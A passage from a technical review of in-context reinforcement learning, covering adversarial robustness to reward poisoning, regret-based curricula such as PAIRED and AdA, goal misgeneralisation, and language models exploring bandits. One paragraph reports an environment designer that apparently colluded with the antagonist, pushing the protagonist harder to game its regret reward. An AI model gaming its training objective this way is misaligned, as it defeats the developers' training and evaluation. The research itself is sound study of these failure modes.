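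*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves a related result for classification. Through adversarial training, a sufficiently deep transformer with linear attention can learn to classify altered inputs as reliably as any classifier could, even in unseen tasks from the same family. Standard training can't achieve this with any amount of data. Kumano also proves that robustness can reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. But the attacker changes only the new input, not the examples in the context, whereas reward poisoning corrupts the context itself.

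### Training on disturbed versions of each task

Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Generalization and Adaptation*, add several disturbed versions of each task to DPT's pretraining data instead of training attackers against the agent. Their method, ICAG, uses disturbances fixed in advance. These affect actions, observations or physical forces rather than rewards, so the results don't show how well ICAG would resist reward poisoning.

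The usual way to train a robust policy π is to optimise for the worst disturbance φ:

π_robust = argmax_π min_φ R(π, φ)

where R is the discounted return. ICAG instead labels each disturbed version with the best action for that particular disturbance:

π_φ = argmax_π R(π, φ)

If wind may push a robot left or right, a worst-case policy has to compromise on behaviour that is tolerable in both cases. ICAG instead learns the best response to each wind, and the agent uses its context to find out which one it is facing. This avoids overly cautious behaviour and the need to solve a difficult optimisation problem for every training task. The method still requires an optimal policy for each disturbed version of a task.

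In Dark Room, the disturbance randomly replaced the agent's moves with others, with a probability of up to 20% in training. ICAG collected more reward than DPT on unseen goals when this probability was 30% to 60%, and when the replacement moves followed new patterns. Dong and colleagues chose eight disturbances per task after finding that agents trained with four took more episodes to adapt to new patterns.

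ICAG also matched or beat DPT on all 11 simulated movement problems tested with an adversary applying forces to the body. The largest gain was on a running four-legged robot, where the return rose from 147 to 172. Without an adversary, ICAG never fell more than 2 points below DPT, and on the four-legged robot it was 19 points ahead. The extra tasks seem to help even when nothing disturbs the agent. QARL, a method that trains an agent and an adversary against each other on one problem at a time, was still clearly better than ICAG at controlling a simulated arm.

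A second method, ICAA, reduces the need for optimal labels. A pretrained model runs for multiple episodes in each disturbed task, and its actions from the later, more successful episodes become labels for the next round of training. ICAA's results in Dark Room improved over five rounds but stayed below ICAG's.

Dong and colleagues prove that ICAG performs posterior sampling over pairs of tasks and disturbances. The proof requires the same conditions as the DPT theorem, including perfect predictions, and does not cover disturbances absent from training.

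Sasnauskas and colleagues tested a similar approach for rewards by training a version of AT-DPT on random corruption instead of trained attackers. With ε = 0.1 and attackers trained against UCB, regret was 22.2 for DPT, 17.9 for the model trained on random corruption and 14.8 for the standard AT-DPT. Random corruption therefore gave more than half of AT-DPT's reduction in regret without any training of attackers, at least for this mild and fixed form of corruption.

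## Training environments chosen to maximise the agent's regret

An adversary can choose the tasks an agent trains on instead of corrupting its rewards. An agent trained on a fixed task distribution can have low average regret and still do badly on rare tasks. If an adversary finds those tasks and adds them to training, the agent has to improve on them.

### Level regret

In this line of research, each training environment is a level. The level regret of a policy π on a level θ is

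Regret_θ(π) = U_θ(π*_θ) − U_θ(π)

where U_θ is the expected return on that level and π*_θ is the best policy for it. Cumulative regret adds up what an agent loses while it learns a task, and researchers mostly use it to judge finished agents. Level regret is one number per environment, and a training program uses it to choose what the agent practises next. The two are equal at the end of a block if the level is the whole block and later rewards count in full. In most of the studies below a level is a single episode, so level regret says nothing about learning across episodes.

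A simpler adversary would choose the levels on which the agent earns the least. The table shows why this fails, using three invented mazes.

| Maze | Best possible return | Agent's return | Level regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Winding maze | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an adversary can choose between a maze whose goal is walled off and a winding maze where the best policy earns 0.7 and the agent earns less. An adversary that minimises the agent's reward picks the walled-off maze, where there is nothing to learn. An adversary that maximises level regret, the gap between the best policy's reward and the agent's, picks the winding maze, because regret is always zero in a maze that even the best policy can't solve. Once the agent also earns 0.7 in the winding maze, its regret there is zero too, and the adversary has to find another solvable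 maze that the agent handles badly.

### PAIRED: protagonist, antagonist and environment designer

Computing level regret requires the best policy for every level, which is rarely available. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, replaced it with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks:

- The protagonist is the agent that the developers want to train.
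- The antagonist plays the same levels.
- The environment designer builds the levels. In the maze experiments it places the agent, then the goal, then the walls one at a time.

Both agents play each new level several times, and the regret estimate is

regret ≈ (antagonist's highest return) − (protagonist's average return)

The designer and the antagonist learn to increase the estimated regret, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. If neither agent can reach the goal, the estimate is zero and the designer receives no reward.

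The estimate also favours levels that are only slightly too hard. Suppose the protagonist fails in both a short maze and a long one, while the antagonist earns 0.9 in the short maze and 0.5 in the long one because quick solutions earn more. The designer then earns a higher reward from the short maze. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the designer has to choose harder mazes, so the difficulty rises with the protagonist's ability.

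Dennis and colleagues proved a guarantee for the end point of this process. Suppose that the three networks have reached a Nash equilibrium, and that the designer and antagonist can't do better even by changing their behaviour together. The protagonist's policy then has the lowest possible worst-case regret:

π ∈ argmin_π max_θ Regret_θ(π)

The proof treats the designer and antagonist as one player in a two-player zero-sum game and applies the minimax theorem.

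The condition about changing together matters because, without it, training can stop while the protagonist's true regret on labyrinths is still high. If neither agent can solve labyrinths, the designer gains nothing by building one, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning to solve them if the designer never builds any. Without this condition, Dennis and colleagues could prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level.

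The mazes PAIRED built became longer during training. The final tests used mazes drawn by people, with ten attempts for each of five trained agents. PAIRED's agents solved 40% of attempts in a labyrinth and 18% in a harder maze. Agents trained against a reward-minimising adversary solved 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random levels (domain randomisation) solved neither maze. The agents had recurrent networks, but Dennis and colleagues measured success in unfamiliar mazes, not improvement from one attempt to the next.

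PAIRED can also fail when the designer and the antagonist cooperate. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a designer that applied forces to the agents. It appeared to tell them apart, pushing the protagonist harder and making the task easier for the antagonist. The researchers did not fully work out how it told them apart. This is harder to do in a maze, because the designer completes the maze before either agent moves.

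The designer also places many walls before it receives a single reward, so it is hard to learn which walls mattered. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) give the designer more frequent rewards and propose a better regret estimate. They report that their method consistently outperforms earlier ones, especially in large environments.

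### Why learning can stagnate at the regret bound

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, found a weakness that remains even when the regret estimate is perfect. Their example combines ordinary mazes, where the agent earns 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with two T-shaped mazes. The goal is on the left in one T-maze and on the right in the other, but the agent can't see which one it is in. A correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one −1.

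If the agent always goes left, its regret is 0 in one T-maze and 2 in the other. Choosing at random minimises its worst-case regret, with an average reward of 0 and a regret of 1 in both. No training can reduce this worst-case regret further. The regret in an ordinary maze is at most 0.9, so the adversary keeps choosing T-mazes. An agent that fails in every ordinary maze can therefore still have the lowest possible worst-case regret, and it no longer gets practice in the mazes where it could improve.

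The proposed refinement plays a series of regret games:

1. Find a policy with the lowest worst-case regret, and note which levels the adversary chose.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour for every history that can occur on those levels.
3. Remove those levels and play the game again on the rest, changing only the behaviour that is still free.
4. Repeat until the adversary has chosen every level.

Beukman and colleagues proved that each round keeps the original regret bound and never increases the worst-case regret on the remaining levels. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates the full procedure with a few rounds. It requires information about which histories can occur on which levels, and this may be impractical to obtain outside small simulations.

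One test of ReMiDi used a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. Sometimes the agent sees which lever it is, and earns 1 for pulling it or −1 for pulling another. Otherwise it has to guess, for 10 or −10. A random guess earns about −9.7 on average, so the unavoidable regret when the answer is hidden is about 19.7, while the regret when it is visible can't exceed 2. The test compared ReMiDi with prioritised level replay (PLR), which has no designer network. PLR samples random levels, keeps those with the highest regret in a buffer and trains on them. It trained almost entirely on hidden answers and failed even when the answer was visible. ReMiDi matched PLR when the answer was hidden and always pulled the correct lever when it was visible.

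Beukman and colleagues built these tests to have large unavoidable regret, which they note had not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. But agents that have to explore normally incur some unavoidable regret, since they can't know the best arm of a new bandit before the first pull.

Memory across episodes can change which task the adversary chooses. If the T-maze stays the same for a block of two episodes, an agent that remembers the first result loses 1 in total, while an agent that fails an ordinary maze twice loses 1.8, so the adversary would now choose the ordinary maze. In the lever game, memory doesn't change the choice. Over a block of 100 pulls, an agent that tries the hidden levers one by one makes 31.5 mistakes on average, for a regret of 630, while even the worst agent loses only 200 when the answer is visible. An adversary that maximises regret summed over the block would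 still favour tasks that take long to search, however well the agent searches them. One that maximises regret in the last episode alone would not, because by then a good agent has found the lever.

### AdA: a curriculum for learning across episodes

Several other studies measure regret after learning. *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defined the regret of a whole learning procedure against the worst-case task distribution. In *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lin, Thomas and colleagues searched for the tasks where the adapted agent's return fell furthest below the best return. In *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023), the adversary maximises the regret of a learned update rule, which still changes the student's weights on each new task.

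In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) used a regret-based curriculum to train AdA (Adaptive Agent), a transformer that learns new tasks in its context. As in RL², the training objective was total reward over a block. The tasks take place in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world in which objects turn into others when certain conditions hold. Some of these rules are hidden. In one test task, the agent has to create a black cube by bringing the right pair of objects together, and then hold it. Bringing a wrong pair together destroys objects the agent needs.

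The main single-agent version trained as follows:

- The pool contained 25 billion tasks, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 sets of goals and rules.
- Each block had one to six episodes of 10 to 40 seconds, and the agent's memory lasted for the whole block.
- The network had 353 million parameters. For the first 4 billion of its 100 billion training steps, it also learned to match the actions of a smaller trained agent.
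- Training took about five weeks on 64 of Google's specialised processors, including a week for the smaller agent.

A version of PLR chose the tasks. It estimated regret from the size of the errors in the agent's predictions of future reward, calculated much as in SARSA, and used only the average error in the last episode of each block. Errors are naturally high while an agent explores, and the team reasoned that these don't indicate a poor policy. Errors that remain in the last episode are more likely to mean that the agent still handles the task badly after it has had time to learn.

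When given more episodes, AdA scored higher in the last episode on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks. The second episode brought the largest gain, but scores kept rising up to 13 episodes, more than twice as many as in the longest training block, and did not rise beyond that. A smaller version with a longer memory, trained on blocks of up to 24 episodes, kept improving over blocks of more than half an hour.

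The comparison with people used 30 hand-designed tasks. A hundred players first practised on 23 other tasks, and each then had one to eight episodes per test task. The median scores of both AdA and the players rose with more episodes, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply as the players did. People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that involves using one object as a tool to move another.

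The comparison with human players supports the claim that AdA adapts about as fast as people in its simulated world, but it favoured AdA in two ways. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. The team had also used results on the hand-designed tasks to choose AdA's training settings, although AdA never trained on those tasks.

### What the curriculum contributed

The team compared PLR with uniform task sampling and with no-op filtering, which kept tasks on which the agent's scores varied, were not already too high and differed from those of an agent that did nothing. Both selective methods clearly beat uniform sampling on first attempts and after practice. PLR also beat no-op filtering, mostly in longer blocks, which the team takes as evidence that regret-based selection helps with longer-term adaptation.

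Another difference may explain this result. No-op filtering evaluated each task on single-episode trials, while PLR used the last episode of a block. PLR could therefore pick tasks that were still hard after practice, even if its error measure did not track regret. The team trained one agent per method because they had seen little variation between runs in other experiments.

AdA also doesn't seem to give up early reward to learn more. An agent that did so would score lower at the start of a long block, but AdA's first-episode scores were the same in blocks of one and eight episodes, even though it sees how many episodes remain. Giving up early reward may not increase total reward in XLand, or AdA may not have learned to do it, partly because its training discounted later reward. The main scores wouldn't directly show whether an agent does this, since they count only the last episode and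 leave out any reward lost while exploring earlier.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, questioned whether the usual estimates measure regret at all. In a robot navigation task, two common estimates were poor guides to which levels the agent could solve only sometimes, and the methods often selected levels it had already mastered. Exact regret, restricted to solvable levels, worked well, so the fault lay in the estimates. Their alternative scores a level by

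learnability = p(1 − p)

where p is the agent's success rate. A level solved half the time scores 0.25, one solved 90% of the time scores 0.09, and one never solved scores 0.

Rutherford and colleagues ran one of their tests in XLand-MiniGrid, a grid-world relative of XLand designed for meta-reinforcement learning, with ten episodes per task. Agents trained on levels selected by learnability outperformed those trained with PLR or on random levels. Besides AdA's, this is the only experiment in this section that gave agents repeated episodes to test adaptation, but the results give overall performance without separating early episodes from late ones. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) has since adopted the learnability score.

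Learnability doesn't solve the T-maze problem. An agent that guesses succeeds half the time, so the T-maze gets the highest possible learnability score even though the agent has nothing left to learn in a single episode.

### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also learn to pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. This can happen when the wrong goal and the right one lead to the same behaviour in nearly all its training tasks. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. If the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner, and it then navigates there skilfully even when the cheese is elsewhere.

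Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction α of the training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most α on average. By the first theorem, if α ≤ ε and training can stop anywhere within ε of the best average return, it may produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal. With α = 0.01, such a policy may be only 0.01 below the best average and still fail in every maze where the cheese is elsewhere.

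By the second theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum has a return within ε of the best on any mix of the available levels. An adversary facing the corner-seeking mouse would choose levels with the cheese away from the corner, because the mouse's regret is high there. The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level, so that zero regret is possible on every level. If parts are hidden, the bound grows by the regret that no policy can avoid, which makes it weaker for tasks that require exploration.

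Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in the second it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse needed keys to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so it made sense to collect every key, but the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

With domain randomisation, the agents pursued the wrong goal unless the revealing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and key worlds, or 1% in the dish world. Regret-based methods needed fewer of these levels, and in the corner world they all generalised correctly at 1%. ACCEL, which extends PLR by making small random changes to the levels in its buffer, did best. When it had the exact best return for each level, it worked in all three worlds at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

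The failures had two main causes. PLR can select only levels it has already sampled, so it can't help if the revealing ones never appear. ACCEL can succeed even then, but only if its changes can turn an ordinary level into a revealing one.

The other cause was a biased regret estimate. The methods didn't have the exact best return for a level, so they used the highest return the agent had achieved on it. In the key world, an agent that wastes time on keys rarely gets a high return on levels with few chests. Its estimated regret there stays low even though its true regret is high, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation.

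These agents had no memory, so the experiments tested only how they behaved on a first attempt. An in-context learner that goes to the corner and finds no cheese could search elsewhere in the next episode. The experiments did not test whether regret-based training would make it do so.

### Language models that write their own environments

A recent method extends the idea behind PAIRED from mazes to programs. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, train one language model in two roles. As designer, it writes an environment in Python together with a hint. As agent, it tries to solve the environment with and without the hint. The designer's regret estimate is

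regret ≈ (average return with the hint) − (average return without it)

so the agent with the hint takes the place of PAIRED's antagonist. An impossible environment scores about zero because the hint doesn't help, and an easy one because the agent doesn't need it.

With a 30-billion-parameter model, the average score on eight mathematics, science, coding and reasoning benchmarks rose from 50.2 to 58.3, compared with 53.0 after training on a fixed set of environments. Regret makes up only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on whether the agent's success rate is close to a target range of 40% to 60%, much like the learnability score.

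The estimate also depends on how much the hint reveals. The designer is not allowed to give the exact answer, but in one example the hint contained almost the whole solution and raised the average return from 0 to 1. A large gap can therefore result from a hint that reveals a lot, as well as from a skill the agent is able to learn.

SPADE's environments can require many steps, so the agent may have to experiment within an episode. The agent's weights change during training, and the final tests used standard benchmarks rather than repeated episodes in one unfamiliar environment. These tests don't show whether the agent became better at learning from its own earlier attempts.

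## Language models on bandit problems without special training

The transformers in earlier sections were trained on bandits or grid worlds, whereas a general-purpose language model is trained mainly to predict text and follow instructions. Its training data probably includes descriptions of UCB and Thompson sampling, but the model may still not explore when given a choice of five buttons with unknown payouts.

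### GPT-4 and the five buttons

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandits with rewards of 0 or 1. In the main bandit, the best of five arms gives a reward with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4. Before every pull, the model receives a prompt with the task, the total number of pulls and the results so far. Five choices, with two options each, make 32 prompt designs:

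- The arms are coloured buttons, or advertisements to show to users.
- The wording is neutral, or hints at the need to balance exploration and exploitation.
- The history is a raw list of pulls and rewards, or a summary of each arm's number of pulls and average reward.
- The model names one arm, or gives a probability for each arm, from which a program draws.
- The model answers at once, or reasons step by step first.

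The main measure was suffix failure, where the agent never pulls the best arm in the second half of a run. In the first section's comparison of hand-written rules, this happened in nearly half of the greedy runs but hardly any UCB runs. With the most basic prompt (buttons, neutral wording, raw list, one arm, no reasoning), GPT-4 had suffix failures in 5 of 10 runs of 100 pulls and in more than 60% of 20 runs of 500 pulls. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse.

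### Why average reward hides the failure

GPT-4's median reward over 100 pulls with the basic prompt was 0.63, on a scale where 0 means always pulling a worse arm and 1 means always pulling the best one. UCB scored 0.55 and Thompson sampling 0.47, although those two algorithms almost never had suffix failures.

In some runs, GPT-4 happened to settle on the best arm almost immediately, and in the others it hardly ever pulled that arm. An agent that gets stuck on a worse arm in half its runs would earn an average reward of 0.5 per pull. UCB's median run earned only about 0.51 per pull over the first 100 pulls, because UCB spends many of them comparing arms. With ten runs of the agent that gets stuck, the standard error of its average would be about 0.035, far too large to detect a difference of about 0.01. Over 500 pulls, UCB's average rises to 0.564 in the runs of Gurjar and colleagues, while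 the agent that gets stuck still earns 0.5. Counting suffix failures reveals the problem in fewer pulls, which matters when every pull requires a paid call to a model.

An agent that picks arms at random rarely has a suffix failure, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues also measured how evenly the model spread its pulls. GPT-4 avoided suffix failures when it gave probabilities instead of naming an arm, but it kept pulling all five arms at similar rates over 200 pulls and earned much less than UCB.

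### The prompt that worked

Only one combination avoided both failures on the main bandit. It used GPT-4 with the buttons, the hint to explore, the summarised history and step-by-step reasoning, and its prompt ended with a reminder to reason. Over 200 pulls, its reward was comparable to Thompson sampling's, and 1 of 40 runs had a suffix failure. With the raw list instead of the summary, 5 of 40 runs had one.

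Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that the external summary was essential. However, the difference between 5 and 1 runs could be due to chance, and the summary was not enough by itself. With a summary, neutral wording and no reasoning, GPT-4 effectively followed the greedy rule, choosing the arm with the highest average 99% of the time, and had suffix failures in 6 of 10 runs. With the raw list, it chose that arm only 52% of the time. The summary seems to have helped GPT-4 exploit, while the hint and the reasoning led it to explore. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) also reports that, without a direct instruction to explore, models often commit early to worse arms.

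### Testing exploitation and exploration separately

A model can fail on a bandit because it misreads the results or because it never collects the results it needs. To separate these causes, Harris and Slivkins (2025) gave models a finished history of five arms and asked which had the highest average (*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often answered incorrectly, especially when the history was long or the two best averages were close. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, was right every time. Misreading the history therefore explains part of the older models' failures. But a model that reads the history perfectly can still fail if it always picks the arm with the highest average so far, because it may stop trying an arm that is actually better.

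Exploiting is harder in a contextual bandit, where each arm's payout depends on information that changes from round to round, so the history can't be reduced to one average per arm. In a small problem with two arms and two numbers on a screen, GPT-5 models did better than GPT-4 models of similar size, but linear regression, a standard statistical method, was a practical upper limit. When GPT-4 could run Python code, it did better than GPT-5.2, but the experiment cost about $70 and took over six hours, compared with a few dollars and under five minutes without code. In another problem, the contexts were objects in a room and the actions were things like eating the food or leaving. Every language model did worse than linear regression, which found the best action about 70% of the time even though the rewards were not linear.

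To test exploration, Harris and Slivkins asked a model to propose a short list of options, which UCB then tried over 1,000 rounds. When Mistral 7B proposed ten films from a catalogue of 1,682, UCB earned a total reward of 735, compared with 570 for ten random films. The model proposed the films before seeing any rewards, so the result shows useful knowledge of films, not an ability to learn from trial and error. Using a model to choose the options for UCB is still practical, because UCB cannot try every film in a large catalogue.

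Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in *When Do We Need LLMs?*. Ordinary bandit algorithms working on numerical representations of text often matched or beat language models that chose the arms themselves, at a fraction of the cost. On a task whose rewards depended on features of the text, the best method asked a language model several times to predict each arm's reward, then picked the arm with the highest sum of the predictions' average and spread, much as UCB does. Its regret was 2.6, compared with 10.2 for LinUCB.

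Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* that reasoning helps models more with interpreting evidence than with gathering it. In their game, one of four buttons turns red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, without reward, and then tries to name the 90% button. An optimal player succeeds in 67.8% of games, and 46 people averaged about 61%, roughly level with the best language model. Guiomar and colleagues split each player's shortfall from the optimal player into losses from poor button presses and losses from poor final choices. Longer reasoning reduced the loss from poor final choices by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poor presses by only 3.0. Several models matched or beat people at the final choice, but every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to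 press.

### How the names of the arms bias exploration

UCB ignores the names of the arms, but a language model reads them along with the rewards. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) measured the effect of these names on a bandit with three arms that pay 75, 50 and 25. In the main results the payouts had no noise, so one pull of each arm was enough to find the best. Each run had ten pulls, and the prompt, including its summarised history, was adapted from the one that had worked for GPT-4.

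The arms' names were random strings, ranks such as "Highest", adjectives such as "phenomenal" and "repulsive", or descriptions that let a reader guess each arm's value. For a farmer choosing a field, the descriptions were productive grassland, rocky hills and arid desert. Helpful names matched the payouts, while misleading names were swapped between the best and worst arms.

Austin and colleagues divide an agent's regret by the regret of an agent that always pulls the worst arm, which is 500 here. An agent that tries each arm once and then stays with the best has a regret of 25 + 50 = 75, or 0.15 on this scale. UCB also scores 0.15. The table shows results for the model recommending clothes to a user in a warm or cold climate, with the average number of arms tried in brackets.

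| Names of the arms | OLMo 3.1 32B | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 0.47 (1.2) | 0.16 (3.0) | 0.15 (3.0) |
| Ranks, helpful | 0.00 (1.0) | 0.01 (1.2) | 0.15 (3.0) |
| Ranks, misleading | 1.00 (1.0) | 0.90 (1.3) | 0.22 (2.9) |
| Adjectives, helpful | 0.10 (1.1) | 0.10 (2.2) | 0.15 (3.0) |
| Adjectives, misleading | 0.90 (1.0) | 0.34 (2.4) | 0.15 (3.0) |
| Clothes, helpful | 0.07 (1.2) | 0.04 (1.7) | 0.07 (2.1) |
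| Clothes, misleading | 0.91 (1.2) | 0.86 (1.4) | 0.56 (2.2) |

A model can beat UCB by not exploring at all when the arm names are helpful. When the names were misleading ranks, OLMo pulled the worst arm in all ten pulls of all ten runs. Misleading names don't fully explain its failure to explore, because it also tried only 1.2 arms on average when the names were random strings. It scored 0.47 with those names, close to the 0.5 average of an agent that picks one arm at random and stays with it. Qwen and Gemini explored like UCB when the names were meaningless.

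Austin and colleagues limited OLMo and Qwen to 150 tokens of reasoning but set no limit for Gemini, so Gemini's better results may be partly due to longer reasoning. The smaller differences are also quite uncertain because each condition had only ten runs.

An option's name can keep a model from trying it, as Gemini's reasoning in one run shows. The climate was cold, and a flannel shirt had given a reward of 25 and a T-shirt 50. The untried tank top would have given 75, but Gemini called it "objectively the worst choice" for the cold and never recommended it. When it did decide to explore, it went back to the flannel shirt. The flannel shirt's low reward was already a sign that warmth didn't matter here, although avoiding tank tops in winter is normally sensible. After one pull each of the flannel shirt and the T-shirt, eight pulls remained. Assuming the tank top's reward was either 75 or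 25, trying it was worthwhile if the chance of 75 was above one in nine.

### Model size, warnings and negative rewards

Larger Qwen3 models explored more when the arms' names were random strings. The 8-billion-parameter model tried 1.6 of the three arms on average, while the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models tried all three. Larger models did not reliably handle misleading names better. When the prompt explicitly described the task as a bandit problem, regret with misleading ranks was 0.95 for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.49 for the 14-billion and 0.79 for the 32-billion. In *TextBandit* (2025), a different test that suppressed step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-4B chose the best arm 89.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for Qwen3-8B.

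Changes to the prompt had large effects. In the clothing task with misleading ranks, a warning that names may be misleading reduced Qwen's regret only from 0.90 to 0.78, but adding "Make sure to explore" reduced it to 0.19. With helpful ranks, the warning and the instruction together raised its regret from 0.01 to 0.17, because it pulled arms it would otherwise have rightly ignored. For Gemini with misleading clothes, regret was lower with the warning alone (0.18) than with both (0.25).

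The history format also mattered for these newer models. When the field names were random strings, Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.38 given the raw list and 0.15 given the summary. This supports the finding on GPT-4, although the bandit was very easy, with at most nine noiseless results in the raw list.

Subtracting 100 from every reward made the models explore. The gaps between the arms stay the same, so the change makes no difference to UCB once it has tried each arm. Yet with misleading ranks in the clothing task, Qwen's regret fell from 0.90 to 0.15, and OLMo's from 1.00 to 0.38. When Austin and colleagues varied the first reward between −2 and 2, Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to switch arms if it was below zero. They suggest that the models judge rewards against a scale learned from text, in which a negative number means failure. The behaviour resembles a greedy rule that values untried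 arms at about 0, and so stays with an arm unless its rewards are negative.

### DORA Explorer

Gurjar and colleagues tested whether raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, would make Llama 3.1 8B explore. They used the same five-armed bandit as Krishnamurthy and colleagues, with 500 pulls, a summarised history and no step-by-step reasoning. At temperature 0, 18 of 20 runs had suffix failures, and regret was 90, worse than the 80 of an agent that picks arms at random. At temperature 1, regret was still 86.9. At 1.5, the suffix failures disappeared and regret fell to 34.6, but the model gave more invalid answers and kept pulling poor arms.

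Their own method, DORA Explorer, leaves the weights alone and changes how the program selects an action:

1. The model lists several candidate actions.
2. The program scores each one from the log-probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. The score is 0.8 times their average minus 0.2 times their variance, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 across the candidates.
3. The program draws an action with probability proportional to exp(λ × score).

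On bandits, λ follows a fixed schedule from 0 to 40 and reaches about 3 halfway through the run and 11 at three quarters. At the start, when λ = 0, all candidates are equally likely. A candidate that scores 0.5 higher than another is 4.5 times as likely halfway through the run and about 280 times as likely at three quarters.

| Agent | Regret: 5 arms, 200 pulls | Regret: 5 arms, 500 pulls | Regret: 9 arms, 500 pulls |
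|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 13.7 | 17.6 | 30.8 |
| Thompson sampling | 17.6 | 25.7 | 43.3 |
| DORA | 15.3 | 28.7 | 45.9 |
| Greedy | 20.3 | 48.5 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 0 | 36.0 | 90.0 | 131.3 |

DORA's suffix failure rate was zero with five arms and 5% with nine. It beat Thompson sampling over 200 pulls, but Gurjar and colleagues had used that same bandit to choose the score's weights and the schedule's speed. The exploration comes from the schedule, which forces nearly random choices early on and must be set with the length of the run known in advance. The model contributes its preference for arms with good averages. Applying the same schedule directly to the averages, without a language model, would show how much the model adds.

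A fixed exploration schedule works badly in text adventure games, so the model decides when to explore. With this approach, Llama 3.1 8B repeated an action in the same situation 185 times across ten TextWorld games, compared with 612 under an ordinary prompt. DORA needs the model's log-probabilities, which most commercial models don't provide. The bandit tests covered only Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both from 2024.

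### Evidence from newer models

Early commitment also occurs in GPT-5 models, at least outside bandits. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the highest point of a hidden curve with one narrow peak among many lower ones. With 36 queries, GPT-5 reached 85% of the maximum. A simple program that spread most of its queries over the whole range and then searched near the best point it had found reached 94%. In a tree with branches that start well and then stop improving, GPT-5 reached 58% and a simple program reached 94%. With longer reasoning, GPT-5-mini's score on the curve fell from 85% to 61%.

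Splitting a fixed number of queries among several independent runs and keeping the best result improved the models' scores. JafariRaviz and colleagues proved that splitting can't help an optimal searcher, so the gain suggests that single runs commit too early. Periodically summarising the history also helped, which shows that summaries are useful beyond bandit problems.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is the only model named in this section that dates from 2026. It shows the same bias from names, but unlike the older models, it explores when names carry no information. It may still have suffix failures on the bandit where GPT-4 failed, because that bandit is much noisier relative to the gap between arms. Even in the noisiest version of *Semantic Bandits*, the noise had a standard deviation of 12.5, half the gap of 25 between neighbouring arms. In GPT-4's bandit, the noise was about 2.5 times the gap.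 The number of pulls needed to tell two arms apart grows with the square of this ratio, so GPT-4's bandit requires about 24 times as many. Ten pulls would reveal little there, and a fair comparison would need runs of at least 100.

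## Training language models to explore

Fine-tuning can make a language model less likely to commit early to a poor option. How the model explores afterwards depends on whether developers trained it to copy a bandit algorithm's choices, to collect reward in a single run, or to succeed across several attempts or many kinds of tasks.

### Copying UCB

*EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) first measured how little a model that hasn't been trained to explore improves over a long run. On bandits with payouts of 0 or 1, Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the best arm in 9.3% of its first 100 pulls and 10.7% of its first 1,000. UCB's share rose from 32.7% to 65.0%.

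They then wrote out UCB's runs as text and trained Flash to predict each of UCB's pulls from the record before it:

L(π) = −E[ log π(a_UCB | history) ]

The objective is the same as in Algorithm Distillation, but here the network is already a language model. The most useful training set held 50 runs of 1,000 pulls each on a bandit whose 20 arms were items of clothing. The best item gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4.

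Nie and colleagues compared every model and method with every other on 16 kinds of bandits. An agent's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which it earned significantly more reward. Fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on runs of the UCB algorithm raised its win rate from 27.7% to 65.6%. The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 60.0% without training when its prompt summarised the history, and UCB itself reached 90.6%. Putting five UCB runs in the prompt instead of training on them helped Flash but made Pro slightly worse.

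The training also transferred to harder bandits. After Flash learned from UCB's runs on easy bandits with five arms, its win rate on hard bandits with 20 arms rose from 34.0% to 48.4%.

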